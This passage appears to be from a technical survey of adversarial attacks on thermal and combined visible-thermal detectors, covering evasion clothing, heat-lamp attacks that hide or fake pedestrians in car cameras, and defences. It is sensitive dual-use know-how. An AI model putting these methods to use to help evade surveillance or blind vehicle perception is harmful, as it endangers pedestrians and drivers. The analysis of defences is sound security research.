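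Newer detector designs may be more resistant. DETR and Deformable DETR use a transformer, a network that compares all parts of an image with one another, whereas older detectors rely more on small neighbouring areas. The HOTCOLD blocks hid 4.5% of people from DETR, and the universal patches hid about 20% in the driving images from FLIR. Even a version of the aerogel clothing designed to fool several detectors lowered the average precision of Deformable DETR by only 16.2 points in a physical trial. The car stickers are an exception, since Deformable DETR missed 83.83% of the cars in digital tests.

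None of the studies reports repeating a trial in another season. For most of these materials, the season could matter more than whether the trial is held indoors or outdoors. A patch at 24 °C on a shirt at 32 °C looks 8 degrees colder than the cloth around it. If the cloth is also at 24 °C, the patch disappears, and on a winter coat at 5 °C it looks hot. Insulation loses its contrast when the air is about as warm as the clothing. An attacker could switch to other materials, but would need to know the conditions in advance.

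### Training detectors on random patches

*Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) argues that thermal attacks look strong partly because researchers have tested them on poorly defended detectors. Its defence adds patches of random size, angle and position to the training images. Some patches are plain black, some contain random noise, and others show the covered part of the image with light and dark reversed. The detector learns to find people despite the patches, and to draw a box around each patch as a second type of object.

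The team trained a version of YOLOv5 without adversarial patterns, then tested it on simulated attacks. The table gives average precision for finding people.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with random patches |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| Patch of random noise | 64.4% | 80.8% |
| Pattern made by the method of Thys and colleagues | 20.7% | 79.0% |
| HOTCOLD blocks | 36.2% | 76.4% |
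| Shaped patches of Wei, Yu and Huang | 50.1% | 91.3% |

The last row comes from a different set of images, in which both detectors scored about 98% without a patch.

Random noise also measures the effect of covering, because it contains no optimised pattern. It lowered the ordinary detector's score by almost 28 points, about half as much as the HOTCOLD blocks did. After the new training, the detector scored only about 4 points lower with the blocks than with noise, so the defence had removed most of the benefit of their design. It could not recover the parts of the body that the blocks hid, and Strack and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to this loss.

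Training with the defence took no longer than usual, and accuracy on images without patches did not suffer. A variant that generated fresh adversarial patterns during training took five times as long and gave similar results. Learning to locate the patches raised the detector's score from 50.9% to 79.0% on the pattern made by the method of Thys and colleagues. An operator could also use the patch boxes as a warning, because someone who hides from the "person" label might still trigger the "patch" label. But the scores measure only how well the detector finds people, not how often it would mistake a cold rucksack or a bag of frozen food for a patch.

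The tests were small and entirely digital. The first four rows of the table are based on 84 images with 154 people, and the last row is based on 97 images. Strack and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about the defence and redesigned the patches to beat it.

The best available evidence on such an attacker comes from the 2026 study of universal patches. It retrained YOLOv3 on a mixture of attacked and normal images, which reduced the success rate of its existing pattern from 86.21% to 28.16%. Optimising the pattern again for the retrained detector raised the success rate to 36.89%, recovering about 9 of the 58 points lost to retraining. However, the retraining used the study's own adversarial patterns, so the result may not carry over to random patches.

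Defences have done much worse against patterns that cover the whole target. The best of five defences tested against the aerogel clothing raised the detector's average precision from 12.3% to only 36.8%. The car stickers succeeded at least 88.83% of the time against each of five defences, including retraining on attacked images. Both results come from digital tests. Strack and colleagues did not test their method on either design, and training a detector on images with a few random squares may not prepare it well for a pattern that covers someone from neck to ankle.

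## Trials against detectors that combine visible and thermal images

Ink can hide people from a visible-light detector, and film or insulation can hide them from a thermal one. To escape a system that uses both kinds of image, an attacker has to do both with the same object. Several research groups have built clothes and patches to do this, and others have simulated them. How well they work depends partly on the materials and partly on how the system combines the two images to reach a decision.

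### Four ways to use two images

Early fusion combines the pixels of the visible and thermal images, usually by adding thermal brightness as a fourth value alongside each pixel's red, green and blue, so that one detector can process both images. Mid fusion combines the internal features computed from each image. Late fusion combines the finished detections by merging overlapping boxes and calculating a new score for each merged box.

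A system can also run two independent detectors and keep their results separate, which can catch a person whom late fusion would miss. Suppose a printed pattern lowers the visible detector's score for a person to 0.2, while the thermal detector still gives 0.9. Averaging the scores in late fusion gives 0.55, so with a threshold of 0.6 the system misses the person. With independent detectors, the thermal score alone is enough for an alarm, provided that the operator lets either camera raise one.

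Early and mid fusion have an advantage in ordinary use because the model can learn from evidence that would be too weak in either image alone, such as a dim outline around a faintly warm shape. But training may also lead the model to weight the two images in a way that an attacker can exploit, as already seen with MFNet.

### When either camera can raise the alarm

With independent detectors, the operator has to choose a decision rule. Let v be the share of images in which the visible detector misses a person, t the share in which the thermal detector does, and j the share in which both do. The system's miss rate is then:

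either camera can report a person: j

both cameras must agree: v + t − j

If the visible detector misses a fraction v of people and the thermal detector misses a fraction t, the fraction j that both miss can't be higher than the smaller of v and t, or lower than v + t − 1. If the two detectors' misses are independent, j is v × t. In that case, two detectors that each miss 20% of people would together miss 4% if a detection by either one counted, and 36% if both had to detect the person.

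The either-camera rule produces more false alarms. If each detector reports a non-existent person in 2% of empty scenes, the system could do so in up to 4%. If both must agree and their errors are unrelated, the rate falls to 0.04%. A guard who checks each alarm on a screen may accept the higher rate, but a car that brakes for imaginary pedestrians is dangerous. The operator could raise both detectors' thresholds to reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss more real people. A fair comparison of the rules would therefore hold the false-alarm rate constant. The trials of two-camera attacks measure only misses, so they show the benefit of the either-camera rule but not the added false alarms.

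The rule also helps attackers who want to flood a guard with false alarms about intruders, because they need to fool only one camera, whereas someone trying to hide must fool both.

### Clothes that combine print and metal

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested all four designs in one physical trial. Their shirt and trousers are a patchwork of printed fabric and aluminium film. The print provides the pattern for the visible camera, and the film appears cold in the thermal image. Because the film is opaque and always silvery, each small area of the clothing can be either print or film, but not both. Kim and colleagues' transparent film can cover the print, but it dulls the colours underneath.

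The choice between ink and metal makes the pattern harder to optimise, since a program can adjust a colour in tiny steps but can't make an area 40% metal. At every step, the team's program adjusted only the colours in a new random selection of areas and only the material in the rest. In digital tests, this raised the success rate against the independent visible detector from 48.2% to 98.8%, and against the thermal one from 46.4% to 99.4%.

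In the physical trial, a phone and a thermal camera simultaneously filmed five volunteers in groups of two to four. The volunteers wore the optimised clothes, ordinary clothes or clothes with a random arrangement of print and film, or held a patch of insulating material from an earlier study. The cameras filmed them indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, from all sides and from 2 to 15 metres away. The 116 videos gave 5,220 pairs of images. The table shows the share of people each detector missed at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

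| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random print and film | Insulating patch | Optimised clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Mid fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Visible image only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Thermal image only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The random clothes are the most useful control. In every row, the detectors' miss rates for people in random clothes and people in ordinary clothes were within two percentage points of each other. Randomly placed metal film therefore had almost no effect, and nearly all of the attack's success came from how the film was arranged. Few of the trials that used only thermal cameras can support that conclusion.

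The sampling was also better than in most earlier trials. The team took one pair of images per second, whereas several earlier studies counted ten nearly identical frames per second of a person who hardly moved. Even so, the results come from only five people.

In this trial, the three fusion detectors missed the wearer more often than either single-image detector. They also missed more people in ordinary clothes, but after subtracting those misses the effect was still 57 to 64 points for the fusion detectors, compared with 52 and 53 for the other two. Fusion may not be the cause, because the fusion detectors come from research published in 2022, while the single-image ones are versions of YOLOv11, released in 2024. A fair test would use the same underlying detector in every design.

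### From two miss rates to one

The most useful number for a buyer is how often the YOLOv11 pair misses the same person in both the visible and thermal images. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues report the two miss rates from the physical trial separately, so only the upper and lower limits of that number are certain. The figures that assume the misses are unrelated come from multiplying the two rates.

| Decision rule | Optimised clothes, possible range | Optimised clothes, unrelated misses | Ordinary clothes, unrelated misses |
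|---|---|---|---|
| Either camera can report a person | 25.6–61.2% | 39.4% | 1.1% |
| Both cameras must agree | 64.4–100% | 86.2% | 19.9% |

The either-camera rule is much better against this attack. If the two detectors' misses are unrelated, adding the thermal detector cuts the visible detector's miss rate from 61.2% to 39.4%. In the worst case, the thermal detector finds nobody whom the visible one misses, and the rate stays at 61.2%. A system that requires both detectors to agree misses more people than either alone, except in the extreme case where it misses as many as the weaker one.

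The true joint rate is probably above 39.4%, because the two cameras film the same person from nearly the same place, and some views are likely to help the attacker in both images. Suppose each detector misses 90% of wearers in half of the images, such as clear frontal views. To match the overall rates, the visible detector would have to miss 32.4% of wearers in the other half, and the thermal detector 38.8%. Even if the two detectors' misses are unrelated within each half, the joint rate is then about 47%.

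The digital tests help little with this question. Their single figure for the pair, 98.4%, is probably a measured joint rate, because it lies between the lowest and highest possible joint rates, 98.2% and 98.8%. But both detectors miss almost everyone in these tests, so the joint rate has to be high however closely their misses are related.

All of these rates also refer to single images. Somebody crossing a car park appears in many, and one detection may be enough to alert a guard. If misses were unrelated from one second to the next, a joint rate of 39.4% would give the wearer less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for five seconds. The real chance is probably higher, because the distance and angle barely change between images, so a person hidden in one is likely to be hidden in the next. A trial that counted complete walks past the cameras would show how often a wearer stays hidden throughout.

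### Patterns made for the wrong detector

An attacker may not know which detector design a system uses. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues optimised a pattern for each of four designs and tested every pattern digitally on all four. Each column shows the patterns' success against one design.

| Pattern made for | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0% | 99.0% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
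| Mid fusion | 81.8% | 100.0% | 39.0% | 0.4% |
| Late fusion | 92.8% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Independent pair | 61.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 98.4% |
| All four | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 96.2% |

The independent pair that used YOLOv11 looks almost immune to patterns made for the fusion detectors, but this resistance has more to do with YOLOv11 than with keeping the detectors separate. The same three patterns succeeded 48.6%, 70.6% and 91.8% of the time against a second independent pair, which used Deformable DETR. That pair also follows the either-camera principle, so it fails only when both scores fall below the threshold, whereas a fusion detector can fail when an attack weakens both images a little.

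An attacker can also avoid guessing the fusion design by optimising one pattern for all four designs at once. This pattern succeeded at least 96.2% of the time against each of them, and between 76.4% and 99.0% of the time against four other detectors not used to design it. So keeping the fusion design secret would offer little protection in a digital test. Success rates would be lower in physical tests, since the clothes made for the detectors in the trial averaged 99.6% digitally and 71.0% on real footage.

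The team also tested eight software defences. Five were general methods, such as retraining on attacked images or compressing images to remove fine detail, and three were designed to find or remove adversarial patches. The attack succeeded at least 70% of the time against each. Jedi, one of the eight, locates patches by their unusually dense detail. Zhang and colleagues also tested it in their study of visible-light clothing, where it did comparatively well in digital tests. On filmed clothes, however, their attack succeeded against it 87.5% of the time, and four of the eight other defences in that study did better. Adding a second camera doesn't remove this weakness of software defences, because the clothes cover most of the body and leave little clean image to recover.

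### One white shape for both cameras

In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used two pieces of white aerogel insulation with carefully chosen outlines instead of a printed pattern. Each piece appears white in the visible image and cold in the thermal one, with the same outline in both. This was the insulating patch that volunteers held in the later clothing trial.

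Because the study counts a success only when both detectors miss the person, its success rate is exactly the miss rate of an either-camera rule. The study also shows why an attacker has to design for both cameras from the start. For each camera, the team measured progress towards hiding the person as:

d = (s₀ − s) / (s₀ − q)

where s₀ is the detector's score without the patch, s is the score with it, and q is the threshold. The person disappears when d passes 1. Suppose one shape reaches 1.6 for the visible camera and 0.7 for the thermal one, while another reaches 1.1 for both. A search that adds the two numbers prefers the first shape, which the thermal detector would still catch. A search that looks only at the smaller number prefers the second, which defeats both.

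The search that used the smaller number produced the 73.33% digital success rate on YOLOv3 reported earlier, while the one that used the sum reached only 50.83%. The attack found using the sum still lowered each detector's average precision considerably, by 85.37 points in visible images and 66.99 in thermal ones. Reporting results for either camera alone would have overstated the attack's danger to the whole system.

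The physical trial used a confidence threshold of 0.7 and about 200 frames per condition.

| Condition | Missed in both images |
|---|---|
| Facing the cameras, standing, indoors, 4 metres away | 73.5% |
| Turned 15 degrees | 67.0% |
| Turned 30 degrees | 46.5% |
| 6 metres away | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

These rates are high for a joint measure, but a later, harder test produced lower ones. In that trial, by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, the separate detectors missed people holding the patch in 21.0% of visible images and 22.2% of thermal ones. The joint rate therefore can't have been above 21.0%, and the visible detector missed 9.4% of people even without a patch. The trial included views from behind and distances up to 15 metres, and used a lower threshold and a much newer detector. Any of these could account for much of the difference. The original figures apply better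 to somebody standing a few metres in front of the cameras, as at a turnstile, than to somebody walking across a square.

In the extended study, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, the team also optimised the patch's position, which raised the digital joint success rate on YOLOv3 by 10 points to 83.33%. The rates against five other detectors ranged from 67.5% to 80%. Optimising the outline for several viewing angles also made the physical patch more successful when the person turned. Retraining the detectors on attacked images helped, but the original patch still succeeded in 50% of attempts.

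### Clothing that switches on

A white shape on the chest or a suit covered in silver squares would attract a guard's attention. The T-shirt in the 2026 study by Long and colleagues looks plain black until its wearer turns on heating elements inside it. The heat turns the black dye transparent, which reveals a printed pattern to the visible camera, and the warm areas form a pattern for the thermal camera. The change takes up to 50 seconds, so the wearer can walk past a receptionist while the shirt still looks ordinary and activate it before reaching the cameras.

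The team tested the design on independent visible and infrared detectors, not on fusion models. In digital tests, the visible pattern was clearly weaker than the infrared part of the design.

| Detector | Visible success | Infrared success |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 80.2% |

The visible and infrared miss rates come from different sets of photographs, so they can't be used to calculate how often both cameras would miss the same wearer. If the same rates applied to paired images, a system that needs only one camera to detect someone would miss at most 38 to 54% of wearers. The visible camera would detect the rest, despite the high infrared miss rates.

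In physical tests, the study reports a success rate above 80% across places such as a lift, a shopping centre and a street. It gives only this overall figure, with example images, so the result is hard to compare with those for the clothes made by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues. The shirt worked at up to 30 metres and at viewing angles within about 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the printed pattern became too small and blurred to fool the visible detector, while the heated pattern still fooled the infrared one. A system that accepts a detection from either camera would therefore detect the wearer beyond 30 metres.

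The disguise may also be less reliable than it looks, because the dye begins to clear at about 28 °C and becomes fully transparent at 32 °C. The shirt in the earlier worked example was already that warm in a cool room. The garment's inner layers should keep some body heat away from the dye, but a black shirt in summer sunshine could easily get hot enough to reveal its pattern without the wearer doing anything.

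### When the two images don't line up

Fusion detectors rely on a person or car appearing in the same place in both images. CamoShift, an attack by Zhu, Ming and colleagues, puts a camouflaged pattern on the target and also shifts the target slightly in the infrared image. The researchers shifted the target by erasing it from the stored image, filling in the background and pasting it back a short distance away.

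An attack counted as a success only if the detector found nothing at either the original or the shifted position. By this measure, the attack succeeded between 57.3% and 65.8% of the time against COMO, a fusion detector, depending on the set of images. The usual definition would give the attacker higher rates. Against YOLOv8 on aerial images, the success rate was 93.7% by the usual definition and 78.4% by the strict one. In the 15% or so of cases that account for the difference, the detector still found the vehicle, but in the shifted place, which is enough for a camera that only needs to notice a vehicle.

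Much of the attack's success came from the shift itself. On the aerial images, adding the shift to the camouflaged pattern raised strict success against COMO from 44.2% to 60.2%. But an attacker can't use a sticker to shift a car's heat to one side of the car. The researchers say the shift represents mismatches that occur when the two cameras differ in exposure time, frame rate or readout method.

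Such mismatches can be large enough to matter. A car crossing 20 metres away at 15 metres per second moves 30 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. If the thermal image is taken that much later than the visible one, the car shifts by about 17 pixels in a camera with 640 pixels across a 32-degree view. The limit on the simulated shifts was 12 to 48 pixels in each direction, depending on the size of the target. Poorly synchronised cameras could therefore produce some of this effect without any effort by the attacker, though the attacker couldn't choose the direction. This makes CamoShift better evidence of a weakness in fusion than of a practical attack. Independent detectors don't need aligned images to find a person, although a system that requires them to agree would still have to match their boxes.

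Retraining YOLOv8 on attacked images lowered the attack's strict success rate from 78.4% to 52.1%, while two methods of cleaning the images left it above 73%. Operators who use fusion could instead synchronise the cameras and check their alignment regularly, which would remove the condition the simulation relies on.

### Does emitted radiation dominate?

*MEC-Patch*, another simulated attack, uses a mosaic of industrial materials on a vehicle. Huang, Nie and colleagues chose from 26 materials, including foil, coated aluminium, ceramic and rubber, that vary in both visible colour and emissivity. Dark aluminium and dark ceramic, for example, can look alike to the eye but quite different to a thermal camera. The researchers argue that such a patch should be more dependable than heaters or insulation, because emissivity is a property of the material and hardly changes with the weather.

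They justify leaving reflected radiation out of their simulation by stating that emission remains dominant in typical driving conditions, when the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings. The full radiation balance shows that this is true of ceramic and rubber, but false for the bare metals. Reflection exceeds emission whenever:

ε < T_s⁴ / (T⁴ + T_s⁴)

A surface at 305 K in surroundings at 293 K reflects more infrared than it emits if its emissivity is below 0.46. Reflection supplies 93% of what the camera receives from the metallic film in the earlier shirt example. The foil in the MEC-Patch library, with an emissivity of 0.04, would emit about 20 W/m² and reflect 401 W/m². Even under a clear sky with an apparent temperature of 253 K, the foil would reflect about 11 times as much as it emits.

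This matters because the metals form the cold parts of the pattern. Between foil and a ceramic with an emissivity of 0.85, the emission-only formula gives a contrast of 397 W/m², but including reflection reduces it to 59 W/m². As Huang, Nie and colleagues say, the cold areas look colder than the warm ones as long as the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings. But on a car at the same temperature as its surroundings, the pattern would disappear, as any emissivity contrast would, while the simulation would still show a strong pattern.

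A clear sky favours the attack. With surroundings at 253 K, the full contrast is 209 W/m², a little over half the simulated value, so a patch on a car roof might work well against a drone's camera on a clear day. The contrast still depends on the weather through reflected radiation, a dependence the researchers had hoped to remove.

Their success rates depend on these simulated images. The rates range from 64.1% to 86.1% across five detectors and three sets of images, and from 53.5% to 59.0% in simulated snow, desert and night scenes. In the snow, desert and night scenes, a patch with random materials hid the target at most 1.4% of the time. The headline rates also don't appear to measure how often the patch hides a vehicle in both the visible and infrared images. In a test of the attack's components, the full patch succeeded against YOLOv5 in 64.2% of visible images and 76.8% of infrared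 ones, so it can have succeeded in both at most 64.2% of the time. The headline rates for YOLOv5 are higher, at 72.0%, 77.7% and 86.1%. If the tests are comparable, a system that needs only one of the two cameras to detect a vehicle would catch many of the vehicles counted as hidden.

### Treating disagreement as a warning

If a person appears in only one of the two images, a system could treat the mismatch as a sign of attack. Huang, Nie and colleagues mention such consistency checks as an obstacle for single-camera attacks but don't test one. The closest tested method described so far is the 2022 training scheme for models with three inputs, which is harder to apply with only two cameras.

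The clothing trial can be used to estimate how useful a simple mismatch alarm would be. The alarm would flag images in which exactly one of the two detectors misses the person, a share of v + t − 2j. If the misses are unrelated, that is 46.8% for the optimised clothes and 18.8% for ordinary ones. If one person in 1,000 wears the optimised clothes, then in 100,000 images of people the alarm would correctly flag about 47 and wrongly flag about 18,800, or about 400 false warnings for every true one. Requiring the mismatch to last for several seconds might help, but darkness or a pane of glass can also make the detectors disagree for long periods.

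A mismatch alarm also fails in the most important case, when both detectors miss a person, because their outputs then agree. Under an either-camera rule, the system already finds anyone detected in only one image, so the alarm adds only that the person might be carrying a pattern.

Comparing the two images directly, before either detector has reached a decision, could reveal more. Kim and colleagues' transparent film, for instance, puts cold shapes in the thermal image that have no obvious counterpart in the visible one. But many innocent objects also differ between the two images, including printed logos and warm engines behind painted metal. The white patch of Wei, Huang and colleagues would be harder to catch because its outline is the same in both images. So would the clothes of Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, because the silver areas in the visible image match the cold areas in the thermal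 one. A program that looks for the patches themselves would have more evidence to use against these two designs than one that looks for differences between the images.

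## Experiments on the image processing inside thermal cameras

The thermal attacks described so far all put something on or in front of the target, such as insulation, metal film or a sunlit board. Bhupathiraju and colleagues instead interfered with the way a thermal camera produces its image. They used a $20 commercial heat lamp, whose radiation passers-by cannot see, to make detectors miss pedestrians who wore nothing unusual and report pedestrians who did not exist.

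### From radiation to image

A thermal camera's lens focuses long-wave infrared onto a grid of tiny heat sensors called bolometers. The radiation warms each bolometer slightly, and the camera turns the resulting electrical change into a number. These numbers form the raw image.

Bolometers differ slightly from one another, and their output drifts as the camera itself warms or cools, so without correction even a uniform wall would look speckled. The camera therefore estimates each pixel's error and subtracts it. A thermal camera has to repeat this calibration regularly during use, which an ordinary camera rarely needs to do. Some models briefly close a shutter to give the sensor a uniform surface to measure. Modern car cameras often work without a shutter and estimate the errors from the scene, assuming that a moving vehicle's surroundings average out over time.

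The last step is equalisation, which compresses the thousands of possible readings into the 256 shades of grey that most detectors expect. The simplest method is linear. It makes the lowest reading black and the highest white, and spaces the rest evenly between them:

shade = 255 × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Here I is a pixel's raw reading, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest readings in the image. One very hot object raises I_max and so changes the shade of every other pixel. The readings in this example are invented.

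| Object | Raw reading | Shade without the hot object | Shade with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold wall | 6,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 6,900 | 96 | 8 |
| Person | 7,300 | 223 | 19 |
| Car bonnet | 7,400 | 255 | 22 |
| Very hot object | 16,000 | – | 255 |

With the hot object in the picture, the person differs from the road by 11 shades instead of 127. Each shade also covers about 37 raw readings instead of three, so small differences within the person's outline disappear. The hot object can be anywhere in the picture and doesn't have to be near the person.

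Better cameras avoid this problem by giving more shades to the readings that many pixels share. If the hot object fills 2% of the image, it takes up about 2% of the shades and leaves about 250 for everything else, compared with 22 under linear equalisation. A common version, plateau equalisation, caps the influence of any one reading so that a large area of uniform sky or road doesn't use up most of the shades.

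### Making pedestrians fade

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that cameras with these better methods can still behave almost linearly. In the laboratory, the lamp lowered a pedestrian's brightness in images from the InfiRay T2S camera by up to 91%. The drop was the same wherever the pedestrian stood, and a linear formula fitted the measurements well.

The paper's explanation is less convincing than its measurements. It attributes the linear behaviour to scenes whose temperatures vary so much that no reading is common enough to reach the plateau cap. But in the usual form of the algorithm, if no reading reaches the cap, the result is ordinary histogram equalisation, which is not linear, though manufacturers' versions may differ. By the paper's criterion, between 19% and 61% of the images in three public collections would trigger linear behaviour at one common camera setting, and between 32%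 and 70% at a higher one.

The team then measured the effect on three detectors, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, all trained further on thermal images. They pasted recordings of the lamp into stored driving scenes from FLIR and applied linear equalisation to every image. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 35%, 30% and 73% to below 10%. The paper's summary describes this as a drop of 50%, but the detailed scores work out to a relative loss of at least 67% for every detector. The two YOLO models were also weak without the attack, so the Faster R-CNN result is more informative. Because the team equalised every image linearly, the scores measure the attack's effect when a camera does this but not how often cameras do it.

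Two other equalisation methods did not solve the problem. One adjusts contrast separately in different parts of the image, which should confine the damage to the area around the lamp, but the detectors still missed 66 to 81% of pedestrians in the stored images. The other splits the readings into a darker and a brighter group and equalises each group separately, and the detectors missed 72 to 87% of pedestrians. They missed a smaller share of cars, 31 to 65% across the two methods.

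Outdoors, the researchers tested the T2S and two more cameras, the FLIR Boson and the FPV XK-C130. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the stationary cameras at night without the lamp, the detectors found the person at least 96% of the time. With the lamp on, the detectors never found the person in images from the T2S or the Boson. The results for those two cameras were the same in daylight.

The team also mounted the cameras on a car and drove towards a pedestrian at 40 km/h. In a separate test, they exposed the cameras to the lamp and then drove at the same speed to see whether the exposure had left behind a false pedestrian.

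| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian reported |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

The ranges cover the three detectors, and "at least" gives the rate for the detector that was fooled least often. The paper's headline figure of 91% for false obstacles comes from the T2S.

The XK-C130 resisted the loss of contrast best, but missing a pedestrian in 43% of images is still not safe. Its manufacturer does not disclose how the camera equalises images, and the team suspects that its method differs from the standard ones, so a buyer can't tell whether another camera would do as well. The Boson might do better with other settings, because the researchers adjusted its equalisation to produce linear behaviour, imitating a scene with very varied temperatures.

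Unlike the crossing test, the 40 km/h test has no miss rate for the same drive with the lamp off. The detectors might have missed a distant pedestrian in some of the images even with the lamp off. That is unlikely to explain a miss rate of 100%, but it could explain part of the XK-C130's 43 to 78%.

### Afterimages from calibration

The false pedestrians in the table come from a weakness in calibration. A camera without a shutter keeps a running average for each pixel, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues model as:

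new average = ω × new reading + (1 − ω) × old average

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average follows the scene. If a hot object stays in one part of the picture, the average there rises, and the camera treats some of the extra heat as its own error and subtracts it from later images. The subtraction continues after the object is gone, leaving a dark mark in its place until the next calibration.

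An attacker can shape the heat source so that the mark looks like a person. In stored images, such marks made the three detectors report a false pedestrian at maximum rates of 91.3 to 100%. The most effective outline showed a person walking across the road, probably because the arms and legs are clearest in that pose. The sun or a vehicle's exhaust can also leave a mark, though not usually one shaped like a pedestrian.

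In the driving tests, the mark lasted through a 500-metre drive, long after the lamp was out of view. The Boson was the hardest of the three cameras to fool, but the team had to use a larger lamp and a different setup for it, so the comparison isn't exact.

The mark comes from the sensor, so it should stay at the same place in the image while the road moves past. A real pedestrian would look larger as the car approached and drift towards the edge. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame might detect the difference. Bhupathiraju and colleagues counted detections in individual images and did not test whether a car's driving software would brake.

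### Reflections inside the lens

When the sun shines into a camera lens, light bounces between the glass surfaces and forms a faint second image, or ghost, on the opposite side of the picture's centre. In an ordinary camera, the ghost usually takes the shape of the lens opening, often a polygon. The thermal cameras have circular openings and special lens materials that preserve the shape of the source, so a hot object shaped like a person produces a ghost of the same shape, upside down relative to the object.

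On stored images, the strongest ghosts made all three detectors report a false pedestrian more than 99% of the time. Ghosts were much less practical on the road because the lamp had to be very close to the camera. The team therefore drove towards it at only 2.5 km/h, slower than walking pace. Faster R-CNN reported the false pedestrian in 76% of images, YOLOv5 in 28% and YOLOv8 in 24%. All of these tests used the Boson. In a talk about the study, Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that ghosts in the other two cameras were too faint to cause any detections.

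### Why the untouched visible image did not help

The lamp leaves the visible image unchanged, so a model that uses both the visible and thermal images should in principle have a reliable source of evidence. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used stored image pairs to test DAMSDet, a mid-fusion model that selects features from each image, and an early-fusion version of Faster R-CNN. Without an attack, both models had an average precision of at least 94% for pedestrians. The table gives the largest effects they found.

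| Model | Fall in average precision (points) | False pedestrians from calibration | False pedestrians from reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMSDet | 31 | 56.4% | 98.0% |
| Faster R-CNN with both images | 80 | 69.7% | 91.1% |

The size of the fall is slightly uncertain because the scores under attack listed in the instructions released with the paper's code, 24% for Faster R-CNN and 55% for DAMSDet, don't quite match those in the paper. By either set of scores, Faster R-CNN lost most of its ability to find pedestrians even though a good visible image was available.

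The likely reason is that the models learned in training to rely on thermal brightness, because people usually look brighter than their surroundings in a thermal image but often not in a visible one. When that brightness disappears, a model may treat its absence as evidence that nobody is there. Average precision for cars fell by only 10 points for Faster R-CNN and 18 for DAMSDet, which fits this explanation.

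False pedestrians show the same dependence. The dark marks left by calibration fooled the fusion models less often than they did the thermal detectors, so the visible image gave some protection against them, but it gave hardly any against ghosts, which are bright. DAMSDet favours thermal features on the assumption that visible ones are unreliable in poor light, and the team suggests that a bright ghost overwhelms its feature selection.

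The team did not report how a detector using only the visible images scored on the same scenes. If it had scored 60%, for example, the early-fusion system would have done better under attack without the thermal camera.

With independent detectors, the effect of the lamp depends on how the system combines their results. If the system accepts a detection from either camera, the lamp can't suppress what the visible detector finds, although at night that may be very little. The system also accepts every false pedestrian in the thermal image. If it requires both detectors to agree, it rejects most false pedestrians, but the lamp can hide real ones.

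Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, recommend weighting each sensor by how reliable it is in the current conditions. They point out that a visible-light camera's failure to show a person in the dark is not in itself a sign of attack. The thermal camera is there to find people the visible one can't, so a system that distrusts every thermal detection the visible camera doesn't confirm at night would lose most of the benefit.

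### An attack without a pattern

Unlike a printed pattern, the heat lamp doesn't have to be optimised for a particular detector. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used simple human outlines to create false pedestrians and no pattern to hide real ones, and the same methods worked on all five models. The attacker doesn't need to know which model a car uses, although some knowledge of the camera helps.

A lamp can also put any pedestrian in the camera's view at risk by hiding them without their knowledge, whereas someone who wears an adversarial shirt chooses to be hidden. An attacker who wants to defeat two independent detectors could use a printed pattern against the visible camera and a lamp against the thermal one, instead of making clothes that fool both. Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test that combination.

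Replacing a visible-light camera with a thermal one would therefore remove most of the vulnerability to printed patterns but introduce a new weakness. Which matters more depends on the setting. The lamp needs power and has to be in the camera's view, so it is less convenient than a printed T-shirt for someone walking past a security camera, but quite feasible beside a road.

### Interference with the electronics

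Attackers can also bypass the lens and target the camera's wiring. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) explains that cables and circuits can act as unintended antennas. A radio signal picked up between the sensor and the processor is added to the raw image data before calibration, equalisation or detection.

Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues tried this on a thermal sensor in 2022. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, the interference disrupted the sensor's data transmission and caused errors in the data. That could blind a camera, but it falls far short of making a convincing pedestrian appear in the image.

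Across the field, devices are generally easier to disrupt than to control. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference with devices such as phones, cars and medical equipment. Disrupting a device can require little more than a steady signal at roughly the right frequency. To make it record a chosen value, attackers usually need detailed knowledge of its internal timing, which they often get by studying an identical device. Most of the reviewed attacks also require the attacker to be close to the target or to touch it. Researchers often assume that stronger equipment would extend the range, but Jiang, Long and colleagues found little experimental evidence for this.

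Thermal cameras have no special protection against this interference, because it acts on a camera's circuits rather than on the wavelengths its sensor records. A nearby transmitter might therefore disturb a visible-light camera and a thermal camera mounted side by side, which neither ink nor a heat lamp could do alone. None of these sources reports testing such a pair.

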